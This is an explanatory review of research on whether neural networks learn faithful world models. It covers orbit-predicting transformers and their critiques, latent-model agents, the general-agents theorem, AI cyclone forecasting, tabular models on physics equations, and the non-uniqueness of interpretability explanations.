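The team then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using force labels for 1% of the observations. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length 1. For an almost circular orbit like the Earth's, the correct force is an arrow of length about 1 pointing at the Sun. The transformer's predictions were still poor, while an oracle given the true state predicted the forces well.

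In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions on five different samples of systems. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The five samples gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three omit the distance, and none contains both masses and the distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered the correct law all five times.

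A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so no model could infer it from positions. To keep the task fair, the researchers included two labelled observations from every test system, which is enough to fix the unknown constant. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was again wrong.

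The results show that the fine-tuned network's answers followed no single law of distance. The strange formulas are not evidence that the network contains five separate laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, including noisy ones. Vafa's team say only that the network extrapolates "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

They also gave three general-purpose models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a full orbit with 2% of the force values, without telling them what the values represented. Most of the results were poor. The experiment was small, with five solar systems and no fine-tuning, and all three models are now well behind the best available.

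### Walkers and Othello boards

Vafa's team ran the probe on five architectures, including the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2, trained to predict Othello moves and walks on five cells. Every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time.

| Architecture | Walker: respects state | Walker: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
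| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the walker, the transformer did worst on both scores, even though the world had only five cells. Scores were high with two cells and fell as the number grew. On Othello, training on games did not improve the transformer's score for respecting state. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored just as high (0.71), and it scored higher on distinguishing state (0.84).

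The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 Othello examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing states rose to 0.85, while its score for respecting them fell to 0.58. The scores are therefore better for comparing networks under identical conditions than as absolute measures.

Other results from the same experiments are more favourable to the transformer. When the team fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one that had never seen a game. Its earlier training therefore helped with a new task that depends on the board. This fits the evidence that Othello networks contain a representation of the board that experimenters can read and edit to change the predicted moves. The probe shows that a network can contain this representation and still not use it as the basis for generalising from a few arbitrary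 labels.

The team's proposed explanation is that networks merge states that allow the same next tokens. Two different Othello boards can have identical legal moves, and a walker in any of the three middle cells can go left, go right or stay. Training on next-token prediction puts less pressure on a network to keep such states apart.

To test this, they split the score for distinguishing states into two parts. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. On the walker, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. In both settings, all five architectures scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a network to output the board. When it got the board wrong, its output often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct board.

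But merging can explain only part of the shortfall. The transformer scored just 0.63 on Othello even where the legal moves differed, and merging by next token should not occur there. The team also didn't run this test on orbits, where legal next tokens have no obvious counterpart.

### Did the bins hide the map?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the transformer received positions, as numbered bins. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied automata.) Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but the network starts with an unrelated random vector for each and has to learn from the data that they are close.

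Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and looked for a direction in its token vectors that matched the true coordinate. The best one had an R² of about 0.86. With coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU, this leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using these vectors, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map cannot compute distances reliably, let alone forces.

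Using simpler data, points on sine waves, they measured how the map depends on the number of training tokens N and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · N^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Extra data helped less at large scales, but reducing the bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal.

A network can also read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa's team had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors accumulate. When the network uses its own slightly wrong predictions as input, the predicted planet soon falls into the star or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With the best settings for each, coordinates then did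 better than bins at every amount of data they tested.

The repaired network still didn't favour forces. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set was the force and its components, and the Keplerian set described the ellipse, including its length, width and orientation. They varied how many past positions the network could see and took the best R² from any layer:

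| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a network with a long window fits an ellipse to the past and continues along it, while one with a short window computes forces. Two positions are enough for Newton's update, as the formula above shows. The long window gave better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest error would therefore have selected the one that fits an ellipse, even though the researchers had generated the data by integrating Newton's equation.

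This shows that an architectural choice can change what a network represents, but it doesn't settle what the original network learned. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and set GM to 1 in every orbit, so the acceleration was always the same function of position. In Vafa's data, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. A window of two positions could not work there, because two positions give only the planet's velocity, and it takes at least a third to see how fast the velocity is changing and so how strongly the star pulls.

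The probe results differ less between the two kinds of network than their names suggest. A probe with an R² of 0.9 still explains 90% of the variance in the quantity it predicts. With GM fixed, two positions at a known interval determine the ellipse in nearly all cases, so a short-window network has enough information for either method. The probes show which quantities are easiest to read from a network, but the researchers didn't alter those quantities to see whether the predictions changed.

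In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, Ziming Liu goes further, saying that the transformer Vafa's team studied is learning Kepler's laws. But the evidence for ellipses comes from Liu's own networks, which used coordinates instead of bins. For the released network, the paper reports only the poor map. The post's broader lesson, that "world models are not unique", is well supported. Liu suggests more varied training tasks as one remedy, because continuing an ellipse fails on chaotic motion, but Newton's laws still apply.

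### Did the test damage the network?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued that the network had learned the physics but fine-tuning destroyed it. Fine-tuning changes every weight, so it can overwrite what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and trained only a linear probe on the tenth of its twelve blocks. The table gives the results for force on 50 test sets outside the training conditions.

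| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small nonlinear network on the frozen network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The raw-input result shows that the probe relied on something the transformer had computed. On our solar system, the frozen probe did poorly on Venus (a correlation of about 0.4) and misjudged the size of the force on Uranus. The fine-tuned network had a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

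Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the weights in the deeper layers by about 10%, and that those layers' activity no longer resembled the original. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed and with distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They call this erasure, although a fall of 0.15 could leave much of the information in place. They think fine-tuning had this effect because every orbit in its data had the same star, the Sun, so the network could fit the data with shortcuts that ignored the general physics.

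Their experiments on simulated gases support the general warning. For a supernova that the original network predicted badly, the frozen probe reached a correlation of only about 0.2, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 0.71. The network had evidently learned something new during fine-tuning, so a good score afterwards is weak evidence of what it had learned before. But fine-tuning is not always destructive. For a turbulent layer of gas, it reached 0.81, almost the same as the frozen probe's 0.83.

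The size of the gap in the orbit experiment is less certain. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for training the probe, whereas the fine-tuning data covered only a narrow set of orbits around one star, so the data may account for some of the gap. They also list a learning rate of 0.001 for adaptation, while Vafa's team tried rates up to 0.0005 and chose 0.0002. A higher rate can do more damage. The use of a single star cannot explain the five strange formulas, however, because those came from the larger experiment, in which the star's mass varied.

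The claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is weaker than the claim about damage. A correlation of 0.91 cannot identify the exponent, because 1/r and 1/r² are themselves highly correlated (0.96, for example, if distances are spread evenly between 1 and 10 AU). The evidence for an inverse square therefore depends on symbolic regression, which produced seven candidate formulas. The best was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that the researchers treat as noise. They also list two simpler candidates that do not resemble gravity. One, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance at every r, and the other, a set of nested sines, grows until r is about 22.

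### Could the force be readable but unused?

Even if a probe recovered the force perfectly, the network might not use the force to predict orbits. By Kepler's second law, a line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet's angular speed is proportional to 1/r² along its orbit, as is the gravitational force. A network that tracks angular speed without representing any force would therefore still contain a quantity that a linear probe for force could pick up.

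*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) distinguishes the question of whether a probe can recover a variable from the question of which part of the computation carries it. Vakalis agrees with Internò and colleagues that adaptive tests can change what they measure, but argues that only interventions, such as removing one source of information at a time, can establish how the network carries the variable. In controlled experiments, even knowing which source would raise the training loss most if removed was not enough to predict which source the network relied on.

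For orbits, an experimenter could change the part of the activations that represents the force and check whether the next position shifts by the amount Newton's law predicts. A stronger test would change the force while holding angular speed fixed. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such an experiment.

The two groups also disagree about the original kind of network. Liu and colleagues say that it lacks the map it would need to compute a force, while Internò and colleagues say that its activations already encode the force approximately. Both measurements can be right, because Liu and colleagues probed the token vectors at the input and Internò and colleagues probed a deep layer. In the early layers, a nonlinear probe recovered the force better than a linear one, but the difference disappeared with depth. The network may therefore encode positions nonlinearly at first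 and convert them to a linear form in later layers. It must have precise information about positions in some form, since it predicts them very accurately.

That possibility counts against Liu and colleagues' inference that a model with a poor linear map lacks physics. They acknowledge in the paper that the map might be stored nonlinearly, but the abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* says that spatial smoothness "is required for any world model to be learned". If Internò and colleagues are right about the deep layers, that claim is too strong.

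The two groups also apply different standards for deciding whether a network has learned Newtonian physics. Internò and colleagues take a correlation of 0.91 with the force, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 at best, as evidence that it has. Liu and colleagues' long-window network had an R² of about 0.9 for force, which they took as evidence that it hadn't, and they classified it as Keplerian. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different data and Internò and colleagues' test was harder.

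Vafa's team do not appear to have published a reply to either paper. Their stated aim was to study how a model learns, not what its fixed activations contain, and much of their result still holds as a claim about learning. A scientist who fine-tuned this network on a few force measurements would have got bad predictions, whether the physics was missing or fine-tuning destroyed it. But Internò and colleagues' objection undermines the further inference that a network that fails the test contains no physical knowledge.

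Astronomers cite the case as a warning about architecture. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the orbit transformer with a graph network that represents the bodies and the forces between each pair. Researchers could recover the law of gravity from the graph network, but its design already assumes that forces act between pairs of bodies, which leaves much less to discover.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues trained a similar transformer, with 7,000 bins per coordinate, to also predict physical quantities from its internal activations. Training it to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the orbits it generated by itself, even though it did not use the extra output when generating them. But training that made a physical quantity easier to read accurately from the network did not always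 make its long forecasts more reliable.

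## Can a learned world model be relied on outside the conditions it was trained for?

A learned world model is usually reliable outside its training conditions only where the new conditions resemble something in its training data. Success on the original task is weak evidence that the model will work elsewhere. An agent can do its task well with a model whose predictions stop matching the world within a second, and a weather model can forecast ordinary days as well as other models do but miss an exceptionally strong storm.

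### Agents that plan inside a learned model

Some agents learn a latent world model. Its encoder turns observations, such as camera images, into an internal vector, and its dynamics model predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. The agent can then compare the predicted results of several actions before taking one.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define when such a model is faithful to its environment. Let zₜ be the encoder's vector at time t, aₜ the action and f̂ the learned dynamics. The model is faithful if, once it has seen enough observations, it meets two conditions:

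1. f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. Predicting the next vector gives the same result as taking the action in the real environment and encoding what happens.
2. Different states of the environment never have the same vector.

The first condition alone is not enough, because an encoder that gave every observation the same vector would make prediction trivial. A faithful model shares the environment's states and transitions, but the definition allows it to represent the states in any coordinates and compute the transitions in any way.

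To test the first condition, the researchers encode the start of an episode and let the dynamics model run on its own predictions for H steps, using the episode's actual actions. They then compare the final predicted vector with the encoding of the state the episode actually reached. The R² between the two is the latent rollout consistency (LRC), where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always predicting the average vector. To test the second condition, they train probes to read the physical state from the vectors.

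Probes alone can fail to detect a bad world model. In one experiment, a planner used the true simulator with noise added to its transitions. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell.

The experiments tested three kinds of agent on simple simulated tasks. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, while TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own vectors, and a separate planner then uses its model. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing up a pendulum. In CartPole, it has to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart, and in Reacher, it has to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Some agents received the true physical state and others received images. The table gives results for CartPole, including agents that received an image together with the true velocities.

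| Agent | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95% | 82% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and velocities | 80% | 5% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and velocities | 99% | 94% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward from an image and velocities as from the true state, even though its predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps, or less than a second. LeWM predicted far better but failed the task.

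The difference comes from how the agents plan. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and then relies on a learned estimate of future reward. LeWM's planner has no such estimate, so it needs accurate predictions for the whole swing, which takes more than 30 steps.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider confirmed this by removing TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy components and planning with its frozen dynamics alone. Swinging up the pendulum or the pole then required planning 20 to 50 steps ahead. Models that received the true state still scored about 900 out of 1,000, as the complete agent did. Those that received images reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough, and both kinds of model scored about 950.

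The same pattern appeared in a larger TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 tasks. Across the tasks, reward and 30-step LRC were uncorrelated (Spearman rank correlation −0.11, p = 0.56). On most of the tasks with a walking robot, the agent earned close to the maximum reward, but the LRC was near zero even though the agent received the true state.

A low LRC could just reflect errors in parts of the vector that have no physical meaning, so the researchers also decoded the predictions into physical states. High reward still occurred together with inaccurate predictions. The result also held when they used the agents' own actions instead of random ones. But their abstract goes too far in claiming that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. With the true state as input, LeWM solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps, and probes recovered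 velocity with very little error. Elsewhere, they present the experiments more cautiously, as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model.

### Why images made the dynamics harder to learn

One cause was the difficulty of estimating velocity. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so an agent that receives images has to infer the speed from several of them. Probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions, especially in these agents.

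Supplying the true velocities at the start of each prediction raised TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC on CartPole from 30% to 81% with three images as input. DreamerV3's score fell from 64% to 38%, possibly because only part of that model received the velocities. Velocity therefore explains some, but not all, of the gap between using images and using true states.

The other cause was the nonlinear relation between observations and states. To isolate it, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the CartPole images with a scrambled version of the five state variables. The scrambling was reversible, so the input still contained the full state. LeWM solved the task after one layer of scrambling, but after two or three it failed because training didn't produce accurate dynamics. The model didn't have to undo the scrambling to be accurate, since it could have learned how the scrambled variables change.

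Vakalis first asks whether any training signal can identify a variable at all (reachability), then whether a probe can recover it (admission) and which source of information carries it (assignment). For example, an object's colour is visible in every frame, but a model has to remember an instruction shown only once. Friction is never visible, but a model can infer it from motion.

A model can fail to represent a variable even when it could infer that variable from its data. In an experiment by Vakalis, a model could have worked out a hidden coefficient from the tokens it had seen, but this would have reduced its next-token loss by only about 0.3%. Probes did not detect the coefficient at any of the locations tested. When Vakalis also trained the model to predict the coefficient, using the same data and number of training steps, the model learned to represent it.

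Training on a reward can leave out even more. Vakalis trained a version of DreamerV3 in a world with four hidden coordinates. Probes recovered little of the four when the target was a single value computed from them (R² = 0.10), and much more when the target included all four (R² = 0.765). These were controlled constructions with simple linear targets, but they show why an agent with one task might never learn the rest of the state. Even when a model does represent a variable, it can still update it wrongly.

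### What an agent with many goals must know

There is also a theorem that seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. The environment must meet these conditions:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the current state.
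- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomising. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

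The proof extracts the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Say that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, and an experimenter who doesn't know this number wants to learn it from a robot. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the gate open at most r times
- press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the gate open more than r times.

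The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so it can only choose the likelier outcome. If r is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and a perfect robot presses blue. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, and it presses red. We can infer a probability of about 0.7 from the switch at 7 out of 10. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

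Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete table of estimated transition probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.2, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.08. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error is at most about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and still have almost no information about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no world model at all.

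In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The average error of the extracted model still fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem concerns the predictive information in the agent's policy, not how the agent chooses its actions. The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on a table that listed the right button for every goal, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues likewise write that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

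This is also why the theorem doesn't conflict with the TD-MPC2 results. An agent trained for one reward, or even 30, has not shown that it can achieve the range of goals the theorem requires. Even if it could, the necessary information might be in its policy or value estimates instead of the component its designers call the dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value estimates may already contain predictive information that makes up for a poor dynamics model.

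*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension requires δ to be below one half, since an agent that presses either button with equal probability can meet a looser standard without revealing anything.

The result for hidden states depends on what the goals refer to. In the proof, they refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the hidden world. Cifuentes also notes that the theorem might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. It is therefore unclear how much a robot with a camera would have to know about variables it can't see.

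### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and now often beat conventional forecasts, which are made by numerically solving equations for the atmosphere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They removed strong cyclones from the data used to train a model called FourCastNet.

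The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, because stronger storms have lower pressure. One version of the model trained on all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another trained without any moment when tropical pressure was below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. This also removed a quarter of the data, so a control version trained with the same amount removed at random but with the strong cyclones kept. Two more versions trained without the strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained each version five times.

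The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. The full and control versions of the model forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without strong cyclones produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

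Ordinary scores did not reveal this failure. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues point out that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. The model could therefore predict where a storm would go but not how strong it would become.

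The versions trained without one region's strong cyclones did much better. They predicted that all the test storms in that region would strengthen, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the full model. The models could thus apply what they had learned in one ocean to another.

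Examples of low-pressure storms helped with this only if they came from the same physical process. The version without strong tropical cyclones had seen plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these were not enough. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts respected a basic balance of forces in tropical cyclones. Above the layer of air near the ground, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly equal the combined outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance, even those from the model trained on all the data. That model's useful forecasts of familiar storms are therefore not evidence that it had learned the forces behind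 them.

FourCastNet is no longer among the best weather models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 178 cyclones and compared them with the conventional system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The newer models and the European system all produce many possible forecasts for each storm. FGN, the best of the newer models, predicted positions better than the European system for about 90% of the 41 eligible storms from 2025. It still tended to underestimate peak winds, which the European system predicted more accurately.

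FGN learned some physical structure. Its training scores each variable and location separately, but after the researchers corrected for errors in each individual variable, its forecasts reproduced how wind and pressure vary together.

Learned models can also overcome their weakness in forecasting cyclone intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and has made live forecasts since June 2025. It predicts cyclone paths more than a day further ahead than the best global models at the same accuracy, and its intensity forecasts are more accurate than those of a specialised regional model.

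Neither result repeats Sun and colleagues' experiment, because nobody removed the strong storms from these models' training data. Learned models can also predict unusual storm paths poorly. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than conventional models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

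### Physical laws in tables of numbers

Scientists also use tabular foundation models, which are general models that read a table of examples and predict missing values without further training. Most were trained on artificial tables generated by random cause-and-effect networks with noise in every variable.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) compared four tabular foundation models with six conventional methods trained on each table, using data from 316 physical equations. Each table had 50, 200 or 2,000 examples, with no noise, 1% noise or 10% noise. The test points came either from the same range as the examples or from outside it, up to twice as far from the centre for every variable.

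The tabular models did best overall, even after the researchers tuned the competing models. The strongest, TabPFN-3, led in nearly every comparison. The tabular models probably didn't succeed by memorising test data, since the researchers checked the training data of the two models trained on real tables and found no physical laws in it.

All the methods did badly outside the range of the examples, so the differences between them shrank. TabPFN-3 still ranked slightly ahead of the best conventional method, but it failed there too. One example is a weight bouncing on a spring as friction slows it down. Given 200 exact measurements, the tabular models matched the motion within the measured period. Beyond that period, their predictions flattened out within about half a bounce. They settled near the weight's correct resting position but missed the remaining bounces.

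Two other tests measured whether models had learned physical laws. When data contain no noise, a model should become more certain as examples accumulate. Three of the tabular models report an 80% range for each prediction, which should contain the true value 80% of the time. With noisy data, the ranges were about right. With noise-free data, the share of true values inside the ranges rose towards 100% as examples were added, so the ranges were too wide and the models behaved as if some noise always remained.

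The other test concerned units. The time a pendulum takes for a small swing might depend on its length, its mass and the strength of gravity, but the only combination of these with units of time is the square root of length divided by gravity, so the answer must be a constant multiplied by that. A model that used units would do better on such problems than the number of columns suggests. Tenachi and colleagues found no evidence that any model did. However, the models receive only numbers without units, so the test doesn't show that they couldn't learn to use units.

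### Which uses need the mechanism?

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose. It therefore doesn't have to reproduce everything about the world.

A model used for short forecasts under familiar conditions only needs to predict well. Forecasters regularly restart weather models from new observations, and TD-MPC2 replans at every step, so errors have little time to build up. Here, accuracy on new data of the same kind is the right test, if it measures what the user cares about. For example, a city planning an evacuation needs to know the model's accuracy for strong cyclones, which make up a tiny part of any global average.

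Long rollouts need accurate transitions because each prediction becomes the input for the next. An error that grows by 10% at every step is about 17 times as large after 30 steps. Climate simulations run for far longer than weather forecasts, without new observations to correct them. A model used for long rollouts can still compute states and transitions differently from the real process, as long as it gets them right. Accurate predictions over one step, or a high reward, are not enough evidence that it does.

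Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that must pursue many different long-term goals needs accurate transition probabilities. It doesn't need to compute them the way the environment does. An agent with a single task can often manage with much less.

To predict rare states reliably, a model needs either a learned rule that still holds there or training examples of the same process from elsewhere. FourCastNet predicted strong storms in one ocean without having seen any there, when its training data included strong storms in another. Without such examples, a low average loss gives no reason to trust the model in rare states, and the orbit-predicting transformer shows how hard it is to establish that a network has learned a law that would still apply.

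Predicting the effects of interventions is the most demanding use of a world model, because passive observations alone may not determine those effects. It requires data from interventions or well-founded assumptions about causes. An agent trained on its own actions has some data from interventions. After thousands of attempts at CartPole, it has evidence about the effect of pushing the cart, but none about the effect of fitting a longer pole.

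## Does looking inside a network show which computation it uses?

Looking inside a network can rule out many computations, but it rarely leaves only one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, can record any value inside a network and see what happens when they change it, which gives them far more evidence than its outputs alone. Yet when one team exhaustively searched some tiny networks for explanations, many incompatible ones passed the field's tests perfectly.

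### Counting explanations in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for explaining what a network does. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its neurons do. The other is to propose an algorithm and then search the network for places that could be carrying out its steps.

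They tried both on a network that computes XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Several algorithms can compute even XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

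For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, which requires deciding which of its output values count as "off" and which as "on". Often more than one choice works. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. If both 1 and 2 count as "on", it is an OR gate, but if only 2 does, it is an AND gate. A reading passed if its gates fitted the values of every neuron in the circuit. On average, 535.8 readings passed for each circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

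For the second strategy, the researchers considered only two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons whose values could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings from neurons to steps, including some for each algorithm. The results therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

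By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, then showed no further significant change. They had expected networks trained on more gates to use their neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternative explanations.

A language model has to learn far more than a network trained on a logic gate, so these counts may not carry over. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why. Their largest example was a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of them. Those last layers were only three neurons wide, so the part of the network they could search was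 still tiny.

### Swapping activations between inputs

The second strategy needs a test of whether a network carries out the proposed algorithm, usually an interchange intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a task with two pairs of objects. The network must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

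A researcher first works out what a swap would do to the algorithm:

| | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: square, square; circle, star | yes | no | no |
| Input 2: square, star; circle, circle | no | yes | no |
| Input 1, with the first result from input 2 | no | no | yes |

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by activation patching, which replaces the activations that are supposed to hold the first result in the run on input 1 with those from the run on input 2. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer yes, although it answers no to both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

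Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons may not work. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates, convert back to activations, and let the network continue. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, and is trained by gradient descent to maximize the IIA.

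### When the map does the work

A more flexible map can make a network appear to use an algorithm that it doesn't use. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that solves the two-pairs task differently. One of its two internal values, D₁, records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. The other, D₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step, without checking the second pair separately.

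With yes as 1 and no as 0, input 1 gives (D₁, D₂) = (1, 0) and input 2 gives (0, 0). Copying D₁ from input 2 into input 1 leaves the answer at 0, but the two-step algorithm predicts 1, so the circuit fails the test, as it should.

Now suppose that the map replaces D₂ with a new coordinate, E, which is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. E shows whether the second pair matches. In the new coordinates, input 1 is (1, 0) and input 2 is (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from input 2 into input 1 gives (0, 0). Because E is 0, D₂ must differ from D₁, so the map sets D₂ to 1 when it converts back. The circuit then gives the predicted answer, as it does for every other swap. The IIA is 100%, but the map, not the circuit, compared the two pairs.

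Sutter and colleagues proved that this is possible very generally. For any algorithm that solves the task, some map gives a perfect IIA, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all texts can
- no layer of the network gives two different inputs the same activations
- at every layer, each possible output follows from some set of activations
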